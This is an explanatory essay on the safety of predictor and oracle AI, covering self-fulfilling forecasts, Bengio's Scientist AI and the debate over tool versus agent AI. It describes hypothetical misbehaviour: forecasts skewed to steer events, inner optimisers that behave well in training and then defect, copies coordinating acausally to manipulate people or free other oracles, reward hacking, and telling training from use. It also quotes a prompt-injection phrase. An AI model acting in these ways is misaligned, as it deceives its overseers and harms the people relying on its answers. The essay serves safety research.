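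The main objection is that nobody knows how to build such a system. Byrnes claimed that any fixed calculation from input to output would qualify, and gave Solomonoff induction as an example, but later withdrew both claims. One commenter agreed that an oracle with no awareness of itself would probably be safe, but doubted that Byrnes's methods would produce one, because a system that affects the world can often predict the world better if it knows about its effect. A reader of Byrnes's *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research* (2019) objected that nobody knows how to make an oracle that isn't secretly an agent. Byrnes replied, without much confidence, that some ways of making safe oracles might not work for agents. In 2022 he added a note to the post saying that it no longer reflected his thinking.

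Training tends to find simple solutions, which might also favour self-awareness. If a forecaster's data include its own past forecasts, it could predict them by storing a separate description of a system like itself or by reusing the machinery it uses to make forecasts. Reusing the machinery is simpler because it takes less of the network's capacity. But the forecaster could do this without recognising that it was predicting itself, much as someone can expect two staplers to work alike without thinking they are the same stapler.

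Even an oracle that never recognised itself could make self-fulfilling forecasts. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* considers a predictor that has only a rough outside view of itself, as it might have of any other machine. In the bank run example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be correct. Suppose the predictor has learned from news reports that "the regulator's forecasting system" always gives the gloomiest correct forecast. It infers that this system will announce 90% and that depositors will panic, so it forecasts 90%. The regulator publishes the forecast, depositors panic, and the rough description turns out to be accurate. The predictor has no preference for either result, and would have forecast 10% if the news reports had said that the system always gives the most optimistic correct forecast.

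Another of Byrnes's commenters offered evolution as a counterexample to this idea, since it has no self-awareness but has filled the planet with more organisms for it to act on. However, evolution selects organisms by how they fare in their surroundings, and a predictor trained on a fixed archive doesn't undergo that kind of selection.

### Different systems with the same training score

Byrnes's oracle would ignore its own influence by design. Ordinary training on an archive might also produce a system that ignores its influence, but we couldn't tell from the training score whether it had. Rubi and Johannes call an oracle consequence-blind if it ignores the effects of its answer when choosing it, and consequence-aware if it considers them.

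Suppose the regulator trains a system on records from years when nobody published forecasts and a fifth of banks like the first one failed. Every system in the table forecasts 20% in training and has the same expected loss, 0.16. The systems differ only once she starts publishing their forecasts and the forecasts begin to affect the bank's chance of failure.

| What the system has learned to do | Forecast in training | Published forecast |
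|---|---|---|
| Predict what happens if nobody reads its forecast | 20% | 20% |
| Report what will be true once people have read it | 20% | 33% |
| Get the best score on this question | 20% | 0% |
| Get the best total score over all its questions | 20% | Whatever leads to easier questions |
| Get the best score, assuming that similar systems do as it does | 20% | Whatever works best if they all do it |

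The system that publishes 20% is consequence-blind. The one that publishes 33% takes account of its influence to be accurate, but doesn't try to gain from it. In the bank run, several forecasts would be correct, so this second system would still need a way to choose among them. Rubi and Johannes expect self-fulfilling forecasts mostly to look good to the people who hear them, since people usually won't go along with a forecast they can see will end badly for them. A bank run is an exception, because each depositor does better by withdrawing even though their withdrawals together ruin the bank.

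Rubi and Johannes also give a reason to expect honest reporting instead of the false zero. An honest system and one that seeks the best score both have to estimate the true probability, but the second must also calculate whether to report something else. In training, this extra calculation never changes the answer, so a training process that favours simple systems would tend to leave it out. This makes the honest system more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Work on Scientist AI includes a formal argument that dangerous predictors are rare.

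A system that seeks the best total score would use its forecasts to influence which questions it gets later. If it earns points for accuracy, it would benefit from being asked many easy questions, such as whether a sound bank will survive the day. If it is only penalized for errors, it would do best when nobody asks it anything. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) notes Bostrom's similar concern that an oracle might manipulate people into asking easy but useless questions. This behavior wouldn't show in training, where the system can't affect which questions come next.

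A system might also try to make its old forecasts come true. Suppose it forecasts in March that a bank will probably fail, and in June the regulator asks it whether that bank or another should get a loan. If it is trying to make its March forecast come true, it will name the other bank, because the first is more likely to fail without the loan.

Developers hope to prevent this by making the reward episodic. Rubi and Johannes think that a safe oracle very probably has to consider each question in isolation, and that this may be almost enough. An episodic reward wouldn't prevent the false zero for the first bank, because that answer improves the score on a single question.

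An episodic reward also doesn't guarantee that the trained system will care only about the present question. Some readers thought it obvious that oracles would be short-sighted by default. Rubi and Johannes thought so too, on balance, but replied that nothing in training specifically pushes a system that way and that they knew of no way to guarantee or test for it. Another reader warned that RLHF can make a language model less short-sighted. If so, the problem is more serious for question-answerers trained on human approval than for predictors trained on an archive.

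Hiding some answers from people, as a counterfactual oracle requires, doesn't determine what the system has learned either. Rubi and Johannes compare it to asking someone whether Harry Potter or Superman would win a fight. The person knows that the fight is imaginary but may still choose an answer that will impress her friends. Similarly, an oracle asked to predict a world where nobody reads its answer could choose the answer for its effect on the real world. It couldn't do this if it hadn't learned that people read its answers. But removing a fact from a network is difficult, and the oracle might infer it again from something as simple as the fact that machines can make predictions.

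### The Predict-O-Matic and its parts

Training on an archive can't reward a system for steering events, but some systems keep learning while people use them. Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about such a predictor, and its characters disagree about what the machine will do. An intern worries that several forecasts could each come true if the machine made them, so it would have to choose among them. A mathematician says that each update only moves the machine's outputs closer to what actually happened, so it might cycle between forecasts instead of settling on a self-fulfilling one. An economist compares the machine to a prediction market whose traders are parts of the machine.

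The comparison with a market suggests how part of a predictor could gain from steering events even if the predictor as a whole doesn't aim to. Traders profit from information that the market price doesn't yet reflect, and one way to get such information is to cause an event that nobody else expects.

Suppose a predictor averages the forecasts of two parts, A and B, which start with equal weight. After each outcome, it multiplies each part's weight by the probability that part gave to that outcome. If both give a bank a 20% chance of failing, their relative weights stay the same whatever happens. Now suppose B forecasts 90% instead. The average rises to 55%, depositors panic, and the bank's chance of failing becomes 90%. If the bank fails, B's weight relative to A's rises by a factor of 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. If it survives, B's relative weight falls to an eighth, but the bank survives only one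 time in ten. B doesn't need to plan this, because a faulty part that gave alarming forecasts by accident would gain weight in the same way.

Real networks don't keep accounts like these, and the story doesn't show which character is right. Krueger and colleagues saw steering much more often when they selected among many learners than under ordinary training. The economist's worry therefore seems more relevant to a company that runs many forecasting models and keeps those with the best records than to one that trains a single network.

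A trained system might also contain an inner optimiser, an internal process that searches for ways to achieve some goal. The usual source for this idea is *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which Evan Hubinger wrote with four co-authors and discusses in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). The inner optimiser's goal may differ from the training objective. In Yudkowsky's biological parallel, evolution selected our ancestors only for reproduction, yet people have many other aims. An inner optimiser in a bank forecaster might have a goal unrelated to banks. If it understood its situation, it could forecast accurately for years to avoid being changed by training, then give a false forecast when a lot depended on it.

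*Thoughts on Dangerous Learned Optimization* is more optimistic about predictors and language models. It argues that they may well search internally for the word that best fits a sentence, but that this is very different from searching for ways to change the world. On this view, oracles are safe if developers train them offline, on data fixed in advance, and the Predict-O-Matic is dangerous because it learns online. Offline training would stop B from gaining weight by causing bank failures. But every system in the table above gets the same score offline, and so would an inner optimiser that understood banks well enough and hid its goal.

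### Copies that reason alike

Episodic reward offers less protection if a system treats its own answer as evidence about what similar systems will do. Suppose the regulator asks 50 copies of a system about 50 different banks on the same morning. Each copy can skew its forecast to calm depositors everywhere. This raises its own expected loss by 0.02 but lowers that of every other copy by 0.001.

If a copy considers only the effects of its own answer, it will be honest, because shading the forecast would lower its score by 0.02 and gain it nothing. If it instead expects the other 49 copies to decide exactly as it does, it compares the result when all 50 shade their forecasts with the result when none do. When all 50 shade, each loses 0.02 from its own shading and gains 0.049 from the others', so it shades its forecast. The copies have then coordinated without exchanging messages, with each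 considering only its score on the present question.

Rubi and Johannes call this reasoning acausal. They hope that training will produce oracles that consider only what their answers cause. But a clever acausal oracle would behave just like one of these in training, where its forecasts don't affect the outcomes. They expect acausal oracles to be better at slow, subtle manipulation, because each could rely on past and future copies to cooperate.

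An oracle might even help to free other oracles for this reason. If earlier oracles reason as it does, its decision to send a message that helps free others is evidence that they did the same, and that one of them is already free and will release this oracle before its episode ends. The decision can't cause the earlier oracles to have sent their messages.

*Oracles: reject all deals* (2019) proposes that oracles refuse all such bargains, and describes this as using superrationality to break superrationality. Superrationality means choosing on the assumption that everyone who reasons as you do will make the same choice. That assumption can support refusal as well as cooperation, since a copy that refuses can expect the others to refuse too. But in the bank example, each copy's expected loss is 0.029 higher if they all refuse than if they all shade their forecasts, so rewarding low losses wouldn't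 teach them to refuse. Designers would have to build in the rule some other way, and the oracle would have to recognise a bargain that nobody had stated. The regulator could also consult systems from different developers, but models trained on much the same text may reason alike.

### Evidence from systems that act

Much of the recent evidence on unintended goals comes from systems that do more than predict. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in November 2025 that a model which learns to cheat for reward (reward hacking) can also become misaligned in other ways. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in a test had attacked an outside company, seemingly to learn how the test scored them.

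*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) attributes such exploitation to using capable models to optimise an imperfect measure of what people want, rather than to particular training choices. It also finds that reinforcement learning doesn't correct the failures.

Developers trained these systems on outcomes, and the systems could act, so the results are only indirectly relevant to a predictor that learns from an archive and returns a probability. The results are more relevant to question-answerers trained by reinforcement learning and to AI forecasters built on such models. A forecaster may output only a percentage and still depend on a model that developers rewarded for getting results in other tasks.

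The regulator's system is most likely to keep to answering if developers trained it only on records that its forecasts couldn't have affected, and stopped training it before she began to publish them. It should also have no control over its own research and no procedure for comparing forecasts by their effects. Even then, she would be trusting that training had produced a system that ignores its influence or reports it honestly, and a good score on past data couldn't confirm this. The system would be acting as well as answering if it chose its forecasts by predicting how she and the depositors would react, or if it gave up accuracy now to get easier questions later. This could also happen without any such reasoning inside the system, if developers repeatedly kept whichever version's published forecasts scored best.

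## Scientist AI: training a predictor with no stake in outcomes

A regulator who uses a predictor trained only on old records still has to trust that training hasn't given it aims of its own. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero to build Scientist AI, a predictor meant to deserve that trust. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how to train such a system, and argues that the training would be very unlikely to produce a dangerous one.

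Scientist AI is a predictor because it outputs only probabilities, but people could ask it much of what they now ask a question-answering system. It can give a probability for any statement that is either true or false, such as "The bank will fail this year" or "The bank is hiding losses." The second statement is true or false even if nobody ever finds out which.

Bengio and twelve co-authors proposed the idea in 2025 as an alternative to AI agents. In a talk that November, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) compared it to the laws of physics, which predict events without preferring any of them. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a non-technical overview from the following March, describes a system with two trained parts, one that proposes explanations and one that judges how probable they are.

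### One sentence on its way through the system

Suppose a bank's annual report contains the sentence "We have no undisclosed losses." Before training, software rewrites it as "The bank's annual report of March 2026 claimed that the bank had no undisclosed losses," which is true even if the bank is lying. LawZero calls this step contextualisation. Apart from direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements, nearly everything becomes a record that somebody claimed something. Only those three kinds of statement keep the plain form, so the bank's payment records might go in as "The bank borrowed overnight on 20 days in February."

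Fornasiere and colleagues illustrate the benefit by imagining an internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat". An ordinary language model trained on that text would learn to repeat the claim, while a model trained on the rewritten text would learn more about the people who make it, without having to accept it as true.

During training, a component called the explainer proposes hidden facts that might account for each record. When the record is a claim, these must include the claim itself, so here one proposal is that the bank really has no undisclosed losses. Another might be that the managers' bonuses depend on reported profits.

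The predictor then estimates how probable each hidden fact is. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from all the data and a set of starting assumptions called the prior. Suppose 5% of banks hide losses. The annual report is almost no evidence either way, because banks that hide losses deny it too. But if frequent overnight borrowing is 12 times as likely at a bank with hidden losses as at one without, the odds that this bank is hiding losses rise from 1:19 to 12:19, a probability of about 39%.

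The regulator asks how likely the bank is to fail. If banks with hidden losses have a 40% chance of failing and the others have a 2% chance, the average, weighted by how likely this bank is to have hidden losses, is about 17%. A perfect predictor would get the same answer whichever hidden facts the explainer proposed, because it would average over them correctly. The explainer is useful because a real network's quick answers are imperfect. If the network's direct estimate is 12% but its estimate by way of the hidden losses is 17%, at least one of its estimates is wrong, and training penalises the inconsistency.

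Publishing a forecast may change the bank's prospects, so a scaffold searches for a figure, say 20%, that will still be correct after publication. A guardrail then uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a harm the designers have specified, such as a run on several banks at once, both if the regulator receives this figure and if she receives nothing. The guardrail withholds the figure if releasing it would raise the logarithm of the odds of harm by a set threshold or more. A threshold of 0.5 allows the odds to rise by a factor of up to about 1.65. If the figure would raise the chance of such a run from 2% to 3%, the odds rise by a factor of about 1.5, so the regulator receives the figure. If it would raise the chance to 6%, the factor is about 3.1, and she is told only that there is no prediction.

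Because the guardrail's threshold is on the odds, it would allow an answer that raised a risk from 50% to 60% but block one that doubled a one-in-a-million risk, unless the designers had set the system to ignore such small probabilities. The guardrail also relies on silence being the cautious choice, which is doubtful when the answer is a warning about a failing bank. Bengio and colleagues accept that such cases need a separate analysis.

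### Does "true" mean true?

The regulator can now ask the system whether the bank is hiding losses, and also whether an examiner would say that it is. The design is safer than ordinary training on text only if the predictor treats these as different questions. Otherwise, she again has the human simulator, which reports what a person would conclude.

Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to distinguish what is true from what people say because one hidden fact can explain many observations. Hidden losses would explain the overnight borrowing, a whistleblower's email, the finance director's resignation and the wording of the annual report. A model that only predicted what each person would say would need a separate explanation for each of these. Sentences in the plain form must also be consistent with their paraphrases, translations and logical consequences, which makes it harder for their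 meaning to drift.

This is a reasonable argument, but it depends on the evidence containing something besides people's opinions. If auditors, examiners and journalists all misjudge a certain kind of loan, and nothing else in the records reveals the mistake, "they would all say so" and "it is true" fit the data about equally well. The best the system could do is say it is uncertain. Bengio and colleagues treat their claims about meaning as assumptions that developers should test, for example by checking whether the answers change when someone rephrases the question. When an audience member at the 2025 talk asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio named this one. He said he had arguments against such a drift in meaning but couldn't completely rule it out.

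The rewriting step is also unfinished. The 2026 paper lists what it must achieve but gives no working method. A mistake could do real damage, because the predictor treats every record as certain. If the software filed an auditor's verdict of "no undisclosed losses" as a measurement, the predictor would treat the verdict as true. Rewriting gives some protection against people who plant false text. A web page that says "ignore previous instructions" becomes a record that the page contained those words, and a rival's rumours about the bank become a record of rumours. But this protection would fail against an attacker who could fool the rewriting software.

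Statements about values are usually recorded as claims, too. The system could estimate the bank's chance of survival after a merger, but Bengio and colleagues don't guarantee that it would correctly judge whether the merger was fair.

The accuracy guarantee for Scientist AI concerns overconfidence, such as giving a statement more than a 95% chance when the true posterior is below 90%. The guarantee is that such cases become vanishingly rare among the questions people ask as training continues. The proof is short because the result follows almost immediately from the assumption that the predictor's answers converge on the posterior. It does not specify how much computing power would be enough.

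### What the training must not reward

A training process is consequence-invariant if nothing in it depends on the effects that the system's published answers have on the world. Developers may not:

- reward or penalise the predictor for what happens after people read its answers, or for how much they approve of them;
- reward it for effects that a model of the world predicts its answers would have;
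- feed the results of its published forecasts back into the same training run;
- choose between saved versions of the model by how well they did in use.

Developers may still train the predictor to answer questions about consequences, such as what would happen if the regulator published a figure of 20%. They may also choose between saved versions by how well each fits the fixed data. After a training run ends, they can start a new run on a larger dataset that includes later events.

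A company would find the last prohibition hard to obey, because any ordinary business would keep the version whose users saw fewer bank failures. But the reduction might come from more accurate warnings or from false reassurance, and selecting for fewer failures rewards both, as in Krueger's experiments with selection among learners.

Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical definition. Roughly, if two futures are equally likely given the past, swapping their labels everywhere should not change how training proceeds. They illustrate it with a marker that moves one step left or right at each turn. The chance of a step to the right equals the published forecast, kept between 25% and 75%, so every forecast in that range is correct. A predictor could therefore steer the marker to position +10 by forecasting a high chance of a step to the right whenever the marker was to the left of +10.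 The symmetry rules this out, because any push at position 3 must be matched by an equal and opposite push at position −3. But a predictor that steered the marker towards zero from both sides would still satisfy the definition.

The rule therefore excludes only preferences that break a symmetry, and the real world may have few symmetries as neat as this one. Bengio and colleagues require the training process to satisfy the rule, because a randomly initialised network will almost certainly violate it. They do not specify exactly how the mathematical definition relates to the plain list of prohibitions, and they say outsiders would find it difficult to check compliance from a system's answers.

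### Choosing among forecasts that would come true

The predictor estimates how likely the first bank would be to fail after each possible announcement, and each of these is an ordinary conditional question with one answer. The scaffold, not the predictor, then chooses which forecast to publish by searching for the fixed point, 33%. Falsely announcing zero would get the best expected score, but training gives the predictor no incentive to favor that forecast, because it never scores the predictor on the effects of what the scaffold publishes.

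These conditional estimates must be accurate, and in March 2026 Fornasiere and colleagues called achieving this an open problem. Later, Bengio and colleagues suggested creating small, artificial situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. No one knows how well what a model learns from such situations would carry over to a real bank run.

If no forecast would come true, the scaffold can publish the one with the smallest error. In the simplified Covid example, that forecast is 50%, which is still wrong by 50 percentage points.

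If several forecasts would come true, the scaffold has to choose one. Fornasiere and colleagues suggested that it could choose without regard to consequences, perhaps by picking the forecast that commits least about the future. In the bank run example, where 10%, 60% and 90% would all be correct, that would presumably be 60%, the closest to even odds. The later paper requires a written, audited rule, but allows the rule to favour the forecast with the lowest predicted harm, which would be 10%.

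Most people would prefer the 10% forecast. But the system as a whole would then be selecting an output for its effect on depositors, which is what makes something an agent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the guardrail is sensitive to consequences, and claim only that the trained network isn't. An auditor can read a rule in the scaffold, but nobody can yet reliably read a preference from a network's weights. The scaffold also has little choice, since it can only pick one of three correct forecasts, which takes about 1.6 bits of selection.

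The risk grows with the number of candidates. The same permission covers any choice among internally coherent outputs, and a scaffold that ranked thousands of them by predicted harm would tend to find those whose harm the predictor had underestimated. It would also tend to favour outputs whose harm the definition of harm misses. Bengio and colleagues write that a definition able to withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, and that theirs needn't be so good because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis. This argument is weaker if the scaffold also uses the definition to rank outputs. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), the source of the interval rule described earlier, avoids the ranking by publishing a range.

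### How likely is a dangerous predictor?

Suppose the designers have chosen a harm, such as a collapse of the banking system. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of that harm by more than a set limit, compared with a system that never answers. Their main theorem is

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

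Both factors are defined by sorting all possible predictors into bands with about the same training loss, so that the members of a band are about equally far from the posterior. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band among randomly initialised networks, before any training. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction within a band.

In whichever band training reaches, the fraction of dangerous predictors is at most C_bad times its starting value, and so at most C_bad times R_shell. An average over all the bands can't exceed this bound either, which completes the proof. The invented figures below show how much the bound depends on the two factors.

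| R_shell (invented) | C_bad (invented) | Upper limit on the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a trillion | 1,000 | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 billion | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 1, so no guarantee |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Bengio and colleagues say that neither factor can be computed directly in practice. They argue that both are small, but do not measure them.

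They argue that R_shell is small because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a mental-health chatbot that could gradually harm 100 users, with 100 critical moments for each. For that harm to happen, the chatbot's guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 moments as safe. If one predictor in 100 made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction that made all of them would be 10^−20,000.

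The paper presents this figure as an illustration and notes that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure is so small because it treats the errors as independent. A network uses the same weights for every question, so a single wrong belief, such as "flattery never hurts anyone", could cause all 10,000 mistakes. If one predictor in 100 held that belief, the fraction would be one in 100. The paper's appendix acknowledges that harmful predictors can be far less rare if harmful errors lie along directions in which many networks vary easily. The argument also doesn't cover harms that a single modest error could cause, because it applies only to harms that require many errors or very large ones.

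On C_bad, Bengio draws a comparison with Go. If one move in 100 is good and a player needs 100 good moves to win, random play wins with a probability of 10^−200. Yet programs learn to play Go very well because their training rewards winning. An outcome that is very rare by chance can therefore become likely when training rewards it. Consequence-invariant training is meant to remove any reward for causing harm, so that a dangerous predictor could arise only by accident.

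Such accidents could happen if networks that contain a general-purpose planner are better at predicting people, who also plan, and if such planners sometimes acquire goals. Training for accuracy would then favour a feature that dangerous predictors share, and C_bad could be large even though no one had rewarded harm. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a planner would still have to give false answers about harm, which would raise its loss if training included enough questions about harm, as they require. But its loss might rise very little if it gave false answers only when they mattered most.

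The paper proposes experiments that could disprove its argument. Researchers could search for dangerous predictors among networks with similar losses, and if they found many, R_shell would not be small. Finding none would be much weaker evidence that it is small. A randomly initialised network is almost never as accurate as a trained one, so drawing networks at random would give no evidence about the most accurate bands, which contain the networks people would use.

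A simpler result doesn't depend on C_bad being small. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, so if the posterior is safe behind the guardrail, the trained system eventually will be too. This still assumes that individually acceptable answers don't have an unacceptable combined effect. If 100 answers each raised the log-odds of a run by 0.1, a guardrail that blocks increases above 0.5 would allow them all. But if their effects accumulated, the chance of a run would rise from 2% to 99.8%. Bengio and colleagues say designers must check this assumption for each use, and suggest setting a limit on total risk and dividing it among the answers.

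### What the argument leaves out

The theorem addresses the danger of a predictor that has developed hidden aims, but it doesn't cover people who misuse an honest predictor. A short seller, for example, might ask which rumour would damage a bank most. Fornasiere and colleagues would restrict public users to factual questions and filter out any about how an agent would behave, but someone would have to enforce this restriction.

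The theorem also doesn't cover honest mistakes. "Safe" means safe according to the posterior, so if the records contain no sign that a forecast could start a panic, the posterior won't reflect that risk and the guardrail won't catch it. The theorem applies to a single predictor, so it doesn't cover several banks whose predictors respond to each other's forecasts. It also doesn't cover agents that developers build on top of the predictor.

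Another gap is knowledge that the network can't put into words. The explainer can show the regulator only hidden facts expressed as sentences, and Bengio and colleagues accept that the latent-knowledge problem is only partly solved. Their safety argument doesn't require a full solution, because they judge whether a predictor is dangerous by what its answers do, regardless of what it knows. But without a full solution, the argument depends more on the two factors being small.

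The posterior might also be manipulated. In Christiano's argument about the universal prior, agents inside a hypothesis supply correct data for years and then a false prediction. Scientist AI's prior may, like the universal prior, favour short descriptions of the world. Bengio and colleagues answer that a posterior that gave significant probability to a malicious agent would also predict the harm that agent would do, which would make the guardrail more cautious. This answer works for a fraudster at the bank, but it doesn't seem to work for agents who control what the hypothesis predicts, since they would make it predict no harm.

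### Critics, and the state of the work

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post written before the 2026 paper, makes two main objections. The first is that the project hasn't thought through what would follow if it succeeded, and would run into the same alignment failures as agents. The second is that the method would fall short for practical and theoretical reasons. For instance, the post questions whether an AI could predict the world while being unable to model itself. The later design largely avoids that difficulty, because the predictor has explicit statements about its own published outputs and trains on questions about their effects.

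Other critics think that the system could work but come too late. In a summary of his interview with Bengio for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rob Wiblin reports their worry that leading AI systems are advancing so fast, and cost so much to match, that Scientist AI may not matter by the time it is ready. Bengio answers that Scientist AI need not cost more than other systems, that developers could build it step by step, and that it might turn out more capable as well as more honest. He said in the interview that the approach requires changing only the training objective and how developers process the data.

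Those two changes could still be expensive. LawZero planned to use open-source models when it launched in June 2025, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. But the 2026 design requires training a full system from scratch, because an existing language model would already have learned to imitate people with goals. Bengio and colleagues suggest converting an existing model only as an experiment. Bengio has also said that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. LawZero began with tens of millions of dollars, which he hoped would be enough to demonstrate the method and persuade governments, donors or AI companies to pay for the rest.

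*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's announcement of the paper, says that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This claim is stronger than the evidence allows. A predictor that matched the posterior exactly would have no hidden aims, but the guardrail would still make it less useful by withholding answers, and nobody has compared the predictor's accuracy with that of an ordinary model. Elsewhere in the announcement, LawZero more carefully describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions. *AI Safety* (2026), a paper on protecting whole AI systems, treats Scientist AI as one layer of defence, to be used alongside independent checks and operational controls.

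Experimental evidence is scarce. LawZero's announcement proposes tests of the assumptions but reports no results from a trained Scientist AI. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* still described Scientist AI as a system researchers were building. The experimental paper on LawZero's research page is about ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it read one sentence, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. The models could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. One of the disturbances imitated dropout, a training technique, so a model might be able to use such signs to tell training from ordinary use. If a future predictor could do the same, good behaviour during training would be weaker evidence of how it would behave afterwards.

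## When answers are turned into actions

Even a predictor with no aims of its own has effects once somebody acts on its output. Tool AI is supposed to limit the danger by leaving every action to a person. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the institute, now called MIRI, for neglecting this idea.

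### The dispute over tool AI

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can take it, change the settings or ignore it. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints his argument, in which a tool and an agent differ by a single instruction. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, such as the deposits in the regulator's bank at the end of the year. The tool then displays that action with its likely consequences and some alternatives, while the agent carries it out.

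Karnofsky argued that a tool would have no reason to trick its user, because neither of its instructions is to make the deposits grow. He contrasted such a tool with the usual picture of an oracle, which he described as an agent trapped in a box. He replied to the objection that a tool would have to act to gather data by saying that it could work from the data it had and recommend what to collect next.

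Yudkowsky answered that the danger lies in searching for the best plan, which both tools and agents do. No program can examine every possible plan, so the plan it finds depends on the shortcuts in its search as well as on the quantity it maximises. People often can't check that plan. If you ask a chess program why you should move a pawn, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. Designers could require the program to give explanations that users understand, but it would then have to choose explanations for their effect on users' beliefs.

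*Tools versus agents* argues that nearly the whole problem lies in that explanation. The best plan for the bank might consist of 400 transfers, phone calls and appointments, and the regulator would judge it from a one-page summary. The search would also favour plans that nobody stops, since a plan she abandoned halfway would achieve little. *Tools want to become agents* adds that the AI is one of the most useful resources its controller has, so the best plan may well be to put the AI in charge.

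How far these arguments apply depends on what the score measures. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) distinguishes advice optimised to produce a result from advice optimised to produce a result if the client accepts it. Suppose the bank has a 60% chance of surviving with a merger and a 10% chance without one. The regulator would accept a frank memo 50% of the time and a memo that plays down the costs 95% of the time. If the system is scored on whether the bank survives, the frank memo has an expected score of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35, and the other memo has 0.575. If the system is scored on whether the bank would survive if she accepted the advice, both memos have an expected score of 0.6, so the system gains nothing by playing down the costs.

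This removes one incentive to manipulate her. But if she accepts mergers only when her own examiners have found the bank sound, her acceptance is evidence that the bank is sound, and the score will make the merger look better than it is. The designers must separate the effects of the merger from what her acceptance indicates about the bank. The method also doesn't guard against a plan that scores well on a badly chosen measure, or one that really would work best with the AI in charge. Drexler himself warns that if advisers compete for customers, appealing advice may sell better than good advice.

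He nevertheless expected people to keep control of the most important decisions. In his account, very capable AI would take the form of many services, each developed for a task, with no need for a single agent that pursues its own goals. People would be under pressure to hand over tactical decisions that must be made quickly, such as launching defensive missiles. Strategic decisions allow more time, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for people to choose from. In a bank run, for example, depositors may empty a bank within hours, but the regulator could decide months in advance when software may suspend withdrawals.

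In 2019, Byrnes defended oracle research against the objection that agents would outcompete oracles. He argued that a safe and capable oracle, once built, could advise people on building better oracles or even a safe agent. He thought people would have to agree at some point not to build the most powerful and dangerous systems, and that oracles were a good place to stop. A rule that advanced AI may only put pixels on a screen is simple, and outsiders might be able to check it, while it would be much harder to define when an agent's impact on the world is low enough. He also hoped that a rogue employee would find it harder to turn an oracle into an unrestrained agent than to remove an agent's safeguards.

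Critics replied that a person who approves everything satisfies the rule without exercising any control. A company that had gained a lot from automation would also insist that its next upgrade was still too narrow for the rule to cover. Byrnes's hope for a technical barrier has a further problem, because it takes little software to make a question-answerer act.

### Two loops

A scaffold can turn a question-answerer into an agent with four steps. Suppose its goal is to keep the bank solvent.

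1. The scaffold sends the model the goal and a record of everything so far, and asks what to do next.
2. The model replies with an action, such as requesting the bank's latest accounts.
3. The scaffold carries out the action, here by sending an email.
4. The scaffold adds the result to the record and returns to step 1, unless the model has replied that the work is finished.

In step 2, the model selects one reply from all those it could have given. The scaffold just follows the instructions in that reply. If training on people's approval has taught the model to prefer plans that look good, the loop will carry out such plans, possibly before anyone has seen them.

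A predictor that returns only probabilities needs a slightly different loop.

1. The scaffold obtains a list of possible next actions.
2. For each action, it asks the predictor how likely the goal is if the scaffold takes that action now.
3. It takes the action with the highest probability.
4. It adds the result to the record and returns to step 1.

In symbols, the scaffold takes

a* = arg max Q(goal | record, a),

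where a ranges over the listed actions and Q is the predictor's stated probability. The predictor may have no preference among the actions. The selection happens in step 3, in a line of code that an auditor can read, and to some extent in step 1, since an action missing from the list can't win. The regulator could write a short list herself, such as a merger, a loan and closure. For open-ended work the list would probably come from a language model, along with that model's habits.

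Changing "takes" to "displays" in step 3 gives Karnofsky's tool. If the regulator always follows the display, the change makes no practical difference.

Prediction is also harder inside the loop than in ordinary forecasting. The effect of today's action depends on what the loop does tomorrow, so the predictor has to forecast the behaviour of the system it belongs to. Choosing the plan with the highest estimated chance of success also tends to select overestimates. Suppose 1,000 proposed plans each have a true 10% chance of saving the bank, and the predictor's estimates are right on average, with independent, bell-shaped errors whose standard deviation is five percentage points. The highest estimate will be about 26%. A plan with a true 20% chance would usually lose to one of the overestimated plans, even though the predictor is honest and has no bias. If developers also score the predictor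 on the outcomes of the actions it helps to choose, it may score better by hiding the better action, as it did with the merger and the loan.

A scaffold can plan several steps ahead with few questions. If each of five steps has ten options, there are 100,000 complete plans, but choosing one step at a time takes only 50 questions, one for each option. This method may miss a good plan whose first step looks poor.

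### The pressure to let systems act

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that people will keep turning tool AIs into agents because agents are more profitable and more capable. Customers mostly want results. For example, a driver wants to get to her destination, and directions are a substitute for being taken there.

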